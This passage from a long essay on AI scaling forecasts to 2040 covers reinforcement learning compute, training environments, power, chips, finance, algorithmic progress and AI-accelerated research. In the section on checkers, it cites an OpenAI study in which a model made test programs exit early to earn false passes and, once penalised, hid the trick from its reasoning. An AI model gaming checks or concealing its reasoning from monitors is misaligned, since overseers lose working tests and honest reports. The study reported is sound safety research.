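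OpenAI published two curves when it announced o1, both showing scores on the AIME. In one, the company varied the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and in the other, the compute o1 used to answer. Both curves were close to straight lines when each step along the horizontal axis meant ten times as much compute. By Ord's reading, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. In the middle of the range, that amounts to

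score ≈ constant + 15 × log₁₀(R) + 30 × log₁₀(T)

where R is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and the score is in percentage points. Ten times as much reinforcement learning is therefore worth about as much as 3.2 times as many tokens, the square root of ten. A later chart, which covers both o1 and o3, has a similar slope, with scores going from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

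The lines must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% at its standard setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of only about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Harder tests leave more room for improvement, so the flattening may be due more to the test than to the method.

Most of the early gains from reinforcement learning came from longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably made from and found that reinforcement learning helped somewhat when both used the same number of tokens, but helped more by letting 3.7 make good use of about 30 times as many. A developer pays for training once but pays for the extra tokens every time someone asks a question.

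### Ord's argument that the cheap gains are running out

Ord argued in November 2025 that reinforcement learning had seemed to deliver large gains for little compute only because companies started from almost none. The table sets pretraining compute to 1 and multiplies reinforcement learning compute by ten in each row. If the slope holds, each row brings the same improvement.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in total |
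| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

The first tenfold increases in reinforcement learning barely raise total training compute, but the last ones multiply it by nearly ten. xAI's July 2025 launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and expected another jump or two in reasoning before further scaling required far more total compute.

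Ord estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute would match one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-2 to GPT-3. Each of those steps took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Older research suggests that 1,000 times more inference compute has the same effect as 100 times more training compute, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so matching one step would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that a millionfold increase in pretraining compute took OpenAI from GPT-1 to GPT-4. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and a millionfold increase in its reinforcement learning would require a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity.

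The direction of this argument is sound, but the estimate of 1,000,000 is uncertain. It relies on a figure for how much more inference is needed to match a GPT step, which comes from studies that predate reasoning models, one of them about board games. Any error in that figure is squared, so if 100 times more inference were enough, the requirement for reinforcement learning would fall from 1,000,000 to 10,000. The slopes also come mainly from one company's results on one maths competition.

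Redwood Research had looked at the same trend six months earlier, and its forecast is closer to Ord's than its more optimistic tone suggests. Both thought the easy expansion would end fairly soon. Redwood expected smooth gains on software tasks for at least another two or three orders of magnitude. It guessed that o3 had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as GPT-4 did for pretraining, and that companies could afford about 30 times more. Ord put o3's figure much lower but allowed for a further 10 to 100 times beyond GPT-5. Redwood also put more weight on improvements to the method, which Ord held fixed in his curves.

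Another reply is that reinforcement learning can pay for itself by shortening answers. If ten times as much training lets a model reach the same score with 3.2 times fewer tokens, it cuts the cost of running the model by 68%. The extra training costs nine times the company's original spending on reinforcement learning, so it breaks even if running the model would otherwise have cost about 13 times that original amount. This is plausible at first for a very popular model, but each further tenfold increase in training costs ten times as much as the last and saves less money.

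Progress has not slowed in the year since Ord wrote. Epoch's best score rose from 153 in November 2025 to 174 in November 2026, faster than its earlier trend. This doesn't refute Ord's cost argument, because he assumed that pretraining had stalled. Cotra and Denain show that OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling quickly again by early 2026. A better base model also makes reinforcement learning more efficient, since more of its attempts succeed. Bouchard used Ord's figures to argue that scaling was nearly finished. That looks wrong so far, partly because developers could return to scaling pretraining, which they had set aside.

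### Environments, checkers and false passes

Reinforcement learning needs environments as well as compute. An environment is a task together with the software in which the model attempts it and the checker that scores the result. In May 2025, Redwood believed that a shortage of useful environments was holding back reinforcement learning more than a shortage of compute was. The supply can grow along with compute if models or simple programs can generate environments, but otherwise it grows only as fast as people can build them by hand.

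In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel thinks it is contradictory to expect AGI soon while celebrating this work, since a system that learned anything like a person would pick up Excel on the job. Spending on these environments suggests that developers don't expect such a system immediately, though it may still make sense as a stopgap.

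Much valuable work has no automatic checker. Skeptic contrasted Go, where the rules decide who won, with original reasoning, which has no such test. Believer answered that a model can score its own attempts if it is better at judging work than at producing it. Developers now do something like this, using a second model to mark answers against criteria written by experts. The OpenAI researcher Yann Dubois discussed the move from verifiable rewards towards the messier question of what users find useful, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. METR's results suggest that gains remain much smaller on work that calls for judgement.

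A weak checker does more harm than adding noise, because the model learns whatever earns a pass. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, gives an example. During training on programming tasks, a model found that it could make the program exit before all the tests had run, and the checker counted this as success. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it learned to keep using them without mentioning them.

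These errors matter most on the hardest tasks. Suppose the checker wrongly passes 1% of attempts because of some trick or flaw. If the model solves the task half the time, only about 2% of reinforced attempts are wrong passes. If it solves the task once in 1,000 attempts, about 91% are, and training mostly teaches the model to pass without solving the task. Patel's ladder of ever harder tasks therefore needs better checkers at every rung, and writing a reliable checker for a month-long project may be nearly as hard as doing the project.

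### Whether this is still scaling alone

None of this supports reading 1, which allows only more pretraining. The slower line on Epoch's chart comes closest to showing progress under that reading, but its 6 points a year also include gains from better methods and data.

Reading 2 includes reinforcement learning and inference compute by definition, and the jump from GPT-4o to o1 is the best evidence for it. That definition relies partly on hindsight, because in 2023 there was no public recipe for making this training work well on language models. A strict judge would credit the discovery of one to reading 3 and only its later expansion to reading 2. Handmade environments don't fit neatly under either reading. Developers can buy them, as they buy chips, but building a bigger data centre doesn't produce more of them. If models learn to build good environments for their successors, that part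 of the work moves to reading 4.

If Ord's slopes are even roughly right, developers have few inexpensive ways left to scale under reading 2. Using only 2025 methods, they could scale up reinforcement learning perhaps a hundredfold and then keep paying for longer answers. To reach transformative AI by 2040, they would probably also need the better methods that reading 3 allows.

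## How far computing power can grow by 2040

Training, reinforcement learning and long answers all use computing power, so its supply matters under every reading of "scaling alone". Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, finds that the training compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

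### Three paths from 2026

The table starts from GPT-6 Astra and shows the largest training run under three assumptions.

| Growth in training compute | Late 2030 (FLOP) | Late 2040 (FLOP) | 2040 run as a multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3-fold a year throughout | 3 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^35 | 700 million |
| 4.3-fold a year to 2030, then 1.5-fold | 3 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^31 | 20,000 |
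| 4.3-fold a year to 2030, then none | 3 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^29 | 340 |

The 2040 figure depends most on when growth slows. Each extra year of 4.3-fold growth instead of 1.5-fold growth multiplies it by 2.9, so a slowdown in 2035 leaves about 1,600 times as much compute as one in 2028. Errors in the other inputs matter less. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is off by a factor of two, so is the result. Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6 for yearly growth up to May 2024, and going from the low end to the high end multiplies the 2030 figure by 2.4. The growth rate after the slowdown has a larger effect, since 1.7-fold a year after 2030 gives about 15 times as much compute by 2040 as 1.3-fold does, but delaying the slowdown by two or three years would have the same effect.

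The slowdown may already have started. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known training run has grown 47-fold in the three and a half years since, or about threefold a year. In July 2025 the largest was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the record hasn't quite doubled since. One reason, as Epoch AI explained in 2025, is that reinforcement learning was at an early stage and took little compute, which let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. The data are also incomplete. About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest, and Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations.

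In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* forecast that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. If the largest run grew threefold a year, it would reach only about half that size by then. But the forecast was about what developers could do, so the supplies they would need are a better test of it than this growth rate.

### Electric power

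Epoch expected power to run short first. Its calculation started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips drawing about 1,700 watts each with their supporting equipment, or 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch and the electricity research institute EPRI later estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

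So far, power for AI has come online faster than these studies assumed. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers were doubling every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 GW. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, it would pass 6 GW in 2028. OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later.

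AI companies can probably afford the electricity. Epoch estimated in 2024 that by 2030 power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips, even if the companies had to pay for the power stations. Time is a harder constraint than money. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but connecting a new plant to the grid can take five years, and a transmission line takes about ten. Epoch thought that supplying far more than 100 GW would need an unprecedented effort.

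The same arithmetic rules out the top path. If chip efficiency kept improving by 28% a year, the rate Epoch measured, a run of 7 × 10^35 FLOP would draw about 1.8 million GW, roughly 1,500 times total US generating capacity. A run of 2 × 10^31 FLOP would need about 47 GW, which is enormous for one computation but conceivable by 2040.

That middle path might run into a different limit, the minimum time each training step takes. Signals have to pass through the model's layers and between chips before a step can finish. Developers can put more text into each step, but past a certain amount the extra text improves the model little. Epoch estimated that these delays would cap a training run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP with the chips and networks of 2024.

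### Chips and memory

Epoch measures chip supply in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. In a 2024 study, it calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If a single developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million by 2030.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of them that year. Epoch AI finds that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027, three years early.

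However, developers don't use all their chips for training. The 2024 study assumed that a company could put 80% of its compute into a large training run. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI power was split about a third each between training, experiments and serving users. If a company used a third of its compute instead of 80%, its largest run would be smaller by a factor of 2.4. The share used to serve customers may grow further, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

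The 2024 study correctly predicted shortages in the packaging of finished chips and in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. By 2026, demand for this memory was causing shortages in other industries (Howell, 2026, *Beyond the Memory Cycle*). Samsung expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028, and is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multiyear contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron has already committed most of its 2027 supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory supplier, sees little chance of supply meeting demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

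These are all sellers, who benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts at high prices. The consultancy Sigmaintell, which does not sell memory, expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 as new capacity opens, and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). Memory makers may worry about the same downturn. Howell raises the risk of overcapacity, and a company that takes that risk seriously will build fewer factories than its current orders would justify.

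Either way, the shortage seems more likely to raise the price of AI compute than to put a hard limit on it. AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers, so they'll probably get most of the memory they want. But the higher price could shorten the fast part of the paths by a year or so, which by the arithmetic above would cut the 2040 figure by about two-thirds.

### Building the data centres

Builders turn empty land into a working AI data centre in less than two years, so construction has not held growth back much. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

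Epoch's list of planned sites suggests slower growth ahead. It goes from 1.1 million H100 equivalents at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, a doubling every ten months. Some of these dates will slip, though a company could announce a larger site. The planned sites would still be enough to continue the trend of 4.3-fold growth. If Hyperion ran for 100 days at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations, twice what the trend requires by then. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, and Epoch judged in 2024 that the links between sites would be fairly easy to expand.

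### Money

The analysts TrendForce forecast that nine large cloud companies will spend $957 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The companies' income no longer covers this spending. In July, The Next Web (2026) cited Epoch's estimate that capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. The rating agency S&P expects six of the largest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

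The rest has to come from investors, who were willing to provide it until the summer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, and if Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while lenders who have no guarantee and are repaid last asked for 8.5%. Epoch concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

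An article in The Information instead calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a total cost of nearly $7 trillion by 2030.

Epoch's judgement dates from August, before AI shares fell. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending. Such a fall doesn't cancel existing orders, but it could do more harm in 2028 and 2029, because the loans depend on guarantors such as Broadcom and Google, and a loss of confidence in AI would hurt borrowers and guarantors at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had listed investor sentiment, along with shortages of chips or energy, among the most likely reasons for growth to depart from its trend.

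Even confident investors couldn't pay for the fastest growth path. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Together they had 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80% of the supply within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. Epoch calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year. If annual spending doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed today's world output by 2034.

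### Patel's 10,000-fold claim

In Patel's 2023 essay, the Believer said that developers could afford to train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, or 2 × 10^29 FLOP, before the cost reached 1% of world GDP. Epoch later forecast a training run of the same size for 2030. AI capital spending has since reached almost 1% of world GDP, but the largest known model used only 47 times the training compute of GPT-4.

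The miss is smaller than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. Believer was pricing one model, while the spending covers every company's data centres, most of which serve customers or run other kinds of AI. Twenty million H100s at their 2024 price of about $30,000 would cost $600 billion, or a little over half a percent of world output. At New Carlisle's cost of $35 billion for 1.1 GW, a 6 GW site would cost about $190 billion. So the claim was roughly right about a single run but misleading about the industry, because no company can get the chips for such a run unless the surrounding market is several times larger.

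Believer also pointed out that societies have spent far more than 1% of GDP on new technologies, and that British railway investment reached 7% in 1847. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats 1% as a ceiling, but spending that doubles every year would rise from 1% to 7% in under three years. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Dwarkesh Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that he expects spending to rise more slowly, to more than $2 trillion in 2028.

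The fast phase therefore probably ends between 2028 and 2032, whichever supply runs short first. The third path, with no growth afterwards, looks too pessimistic. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a developer that held compute flat would spend 23% less on its largest run each year. Increasing compute 1.5-fold a year would require spending to rise about 15% a year, which is much more plausible.

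### What a slowdown does to a forecast

Training compute takes 19 months to grow tenfold if it grows 4.3-fold a year, and nearly six years if it grows 1.5-fold a year. A forecaster who thinks that some unknown amount of compute would be enough for transformative AI should therefore put much more of the probability of its arrival on the years of fast growth.

Suppose the compute required for transformative AI is equally likely to fall anywhere within the next six orders of magnitude, and that transformative AI arrives as soon as a training run uses that much. Fast growth then adds about 11 percentage points a year to the probability of transformative AI, which reaches 42% by late 2030. After the slowdown, each year adds only 3 points, and the probability reaches about 72% in 2040. If the slowdown comes in 2028 instead, the 2040 figure is 56%, and if compute stops growing in 2030, it stays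 at 42%. Skeptic's run of 10^35 FLOP would be out of reach on both of these slower paths. The six orders of magnitude are invented. A wider range would lower all the percentages, but with any range the probability would rise more slowly after 2030.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates the length of the long second path that Patel described. It projects that compute will grow only a third to a quarter as fast starting between 2027 and 2029. At that pace, repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

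This argument is sound for readings 1 and 2. It is weaker for reading 3, because researchers can keep finding better methods with a fixed stock of chips, though they also need compute to test them. Epoch expects no "wall" in 2029 for similar reasons. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and companies would keep training new models. Under reading 4, the slowdown might not happen. Epoch makes one exception to its limit on spending, for a world in which AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically, and by then the question about 2040 would be largely settled.

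## How much progress comes from better methods rather than scale

If growth in computing power slows around 2030, developers will depend more on getting better results from the compute they have. Such improvements, which researchers call algorithmic progress, include better network designs, training procedures and data. Reading 1 leaves them out and reading 3 relies on them, so the gap between the two depends on how much these improvements contribute.

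### Methods as a multiplier on compute

Researchers, including Patel and Han, usually measure the gain from a better method as how many times less compute it needs to reach the same result. Effective compute is the compute a developer actually uses multiplied by all such gains since a chosen starting date.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company would probably calculate a year's gain from better methods. The company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It then extends the scaling curve for its 2025 methods and finds that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain from methods is therefore 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. Together with the threefold increase in training compute, this gives a tenfold increase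 in effective compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI published the best-known outside estimate of how fast methods improve in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard test texts and fitted a scaling law that accounts for methods improving over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Their 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to yearly gains between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement in model performance than better methods did.

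Ho and colleagues (2025) measured progress by benchmark scores instead of loss and found that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. They consider this higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Some difference is expected because reinforcement learning and longer answers raise benchmark scores without lowering loss. The estimate is uncertain because companies rarely publish their training compute. Over ten years, a 2.8-fold yearly gain compounds to about 33,000-fold, and a sixfold gain to about 60 million-fold.

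Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, suggests that such figures may count some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, buying more chips creates bottlenecks that cut this to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain from methods, while an outsider who assumes that chips always run at 60% has already counted the same gain as compute.

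The post tests its account on nanochat, a small recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. The post's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuned to the chips 2.5, and better data 8. If that is right, data contributed most, as in Patel and Han's experiment, and learning algorithms improved by only about 26% a year.

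### Methods that work better at larger scale

Some methods save more compute as training runs get larger. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts network is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10^20 FLOP, and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Suppose a developer moves from an ordinary network at 10^20 FLOP to a mixture-of-experts network at 10^25. An ordinary network would need 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so effective compute has grown 400,000-fold. The share of that growth that came from the new method depends on the order of the changes. The method contributed a 1.1-fold gain if the developer adopted it before scaling up, and a fourfold gain if the developer adopted it afterward.

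| Order of the changes | Gain from the new method | Gain from the larger run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New method, then larger run | 1.1-fold | 364,000-fold |
| Larger run, then new method | 4-fold | 100,000-fold |

Both rows are correct, and nothing in the data favours one over the other.

Gundlach and colleagues found that this problem affects most of the measured progress. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach's team tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, whose effects they took from existing research, added less than another tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that they attributed about a twofold gain to mixture-of-experts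 and less than a 1.5-fold gain to five smaller changes combined.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened. When they extrapolated that advantage to the largest runs of 2023, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, since nobody has trained an LSTM with as much compute as GPT-4.

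The contributions of scale and methods therefore can't be fully separated. A developer who had kept scaling LSTMs would have gained far less from the same chips, and one who had invented the transformer but never scaled it up would have gained little. This doesn't strengthen the case for Reading 1, because Reading 1 assumes today's methods, and the scaling laws fitted to transformers already reflect how well they scale.

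One problem with Reading 3 is that some of the measured yearly gains from methods came from older inventions, whose advantage grew as compute increased about fourfold a year. Those gains will probably shrink when compute growth slows. Davidson estimates the effect by repeating the company's calculation with the 2026 methods in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Davidson considers the correction small for companies that compare their methods every few months, but it is much larger for a study that covers eleven years.

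### Anthropic's models of 2026

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that the FLOP total includes reinforcement learning.

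If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train it. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than half of that, and those at the frontier are much more capable than GPT-4.5. Neither reading 1 nor reading 2 easily explains this, because the training runs were no larger than before, even counting reinforcement learning.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, gives losses that also suggest better methods. Opus 5.5, from a smaller line of models than Fable, came out in September with a loss of 0.243, compared with 0.248 for Fable 5.1 a month earlier. This is only suggestive, because a smaller model can also reach a lower loss by training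 on more text.

Anthropic has a political interest in showing that strong models need little compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), it has argued since June that regulation of large developers should start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. But the lower threshold would apply to more of Anthropic's own models, and McCandlish admits that disclosing the figure hurts the company competitively, so deliberate exaggeration seems unlikely.

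Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits with the rest if we separate the compute used in a single training run from the compute a company uses for everything else. Experiments and synthetic data take a lot of compute that doesn't count towards the training run. If a company used 10^27 FLOP on thousands of experiments and then trained its model with 10^26 FLOP, the result would look like an impressive gain from methods, but a company with few chips could not have found those methods.

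Even so, Anthropic's figures provide evidence that Gundlach's study could not. If Anthropic's training runs stayed near the same size while its models improved, the improvement can't have come mainly from old inventions that help more at larger scale. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. That would be a strong form of reading 3.

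### What methods could add by 2040

On the middle path, where compute grows fast until 2030 and then 1.5-fold a year, the largest run of late 2040 would use about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The table multiplies this figure by 14 years of gains from better methods, using the range from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues and the later sixfold estimate.

| Yearly gain from methods | Total gain by late 2040 | Effective compute (FLOP) |
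| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2 × 10^31 |
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 4,100 | 8 × 10^34 |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 2.1 million | 4 × 10^37 |
| Sixfold | 78 billion | 2 × 10^42 |

Skeptic's training run of 10^35 FLOP is 5,000 times too large if methods stay fixed, but even the slowest measured rate of progress in methods would make up almost all of that difference. Skeptic also assumed the methods of about 2022, so the gains made since then would probably cover the rest.

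The last two rows are not forecasts. Nobody knows whether methods can improve another millionfold, and some kinds of improvement have a ceiling. For example, a chip can't run at more than 100% of its peak speed. But reading 3 doesn't depend on those rows. If Skeptic's number is right, reading 3 requires methods to keep improving at roughly the slowest rate anyone has estimated, even after growth in compute slows.

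### AI systems that speed up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the loop in reading 4, where each generation of models helps to build the next. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised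 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fits the data once the chart includes unreleased internal models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

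Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Suppose compute and methods used to contribute equally to the growth of effective compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

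Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its previous path, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more to hold the new pace. Cotra's final guess is therefore about ten times, which is equivalent to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

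This was a large change in the field's view. Before METR's report, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold effect of this kind as very unlikely.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the loop will get much stronger, because machine-learning research resembles the problems that AI already solves. AI systems have settled hundreds of well-defined mathematical questions, including one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which took 88 hours. They did this largely by persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. They are less good at building new theories or deciding which questions are worth asking.

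Patel thinks this weakness matters more in mathematics than in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a long list of settled conjectures only partly substitutes for that understanding. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can use the method even if nobody understands why it works. Patel cites the transformer as an idea that people could have found earlier. Researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to train faster and connect distant parts of a text, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have combined the existing ideas two years sooner.

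AI research resembles theorem proving in the form of its problems, but its answers are harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little compute. To check a training method, a company has to train models, and the result is noisy. Small models take little compute to train, but they can mislead when a method's value depends on scale. A system that tested thousands of ideas at 10^20 FLOP might reject one that, like the method in Davidson's example, saves 10% at that scale but 75% at 10^25 FLOP. The transformer is a real example, since its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. AI research is probably easier to automate than most science, though harder than proving theorems.

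### Where the loop could break

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links. More capable models provide more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The main objections concern different links.

nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's speed-up, that large-scale reinforcement learning reached the company later than it reached OpenAI, is a challenge to the evidence for the first link. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress says little about how much research its models were doing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised a similar possibility before METR's study, and added that Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. METR's own analysis gives the catch-up theory some support, since the speed-up drops from 1.9 to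 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

This account doesn't easily explain Anthropic's pretraining losses, because reinforcement learning does not affect them. According to 机器之心's figures, the loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, then dropped to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 in an unreleased model in November. Late reinforcement learning may explain much of the change in late 2025, though METR also saw causes other than AI in that period. Something else was improving pretraining in 2026. The scores of unreleased models on Anthropic's index were also still rising, from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November.

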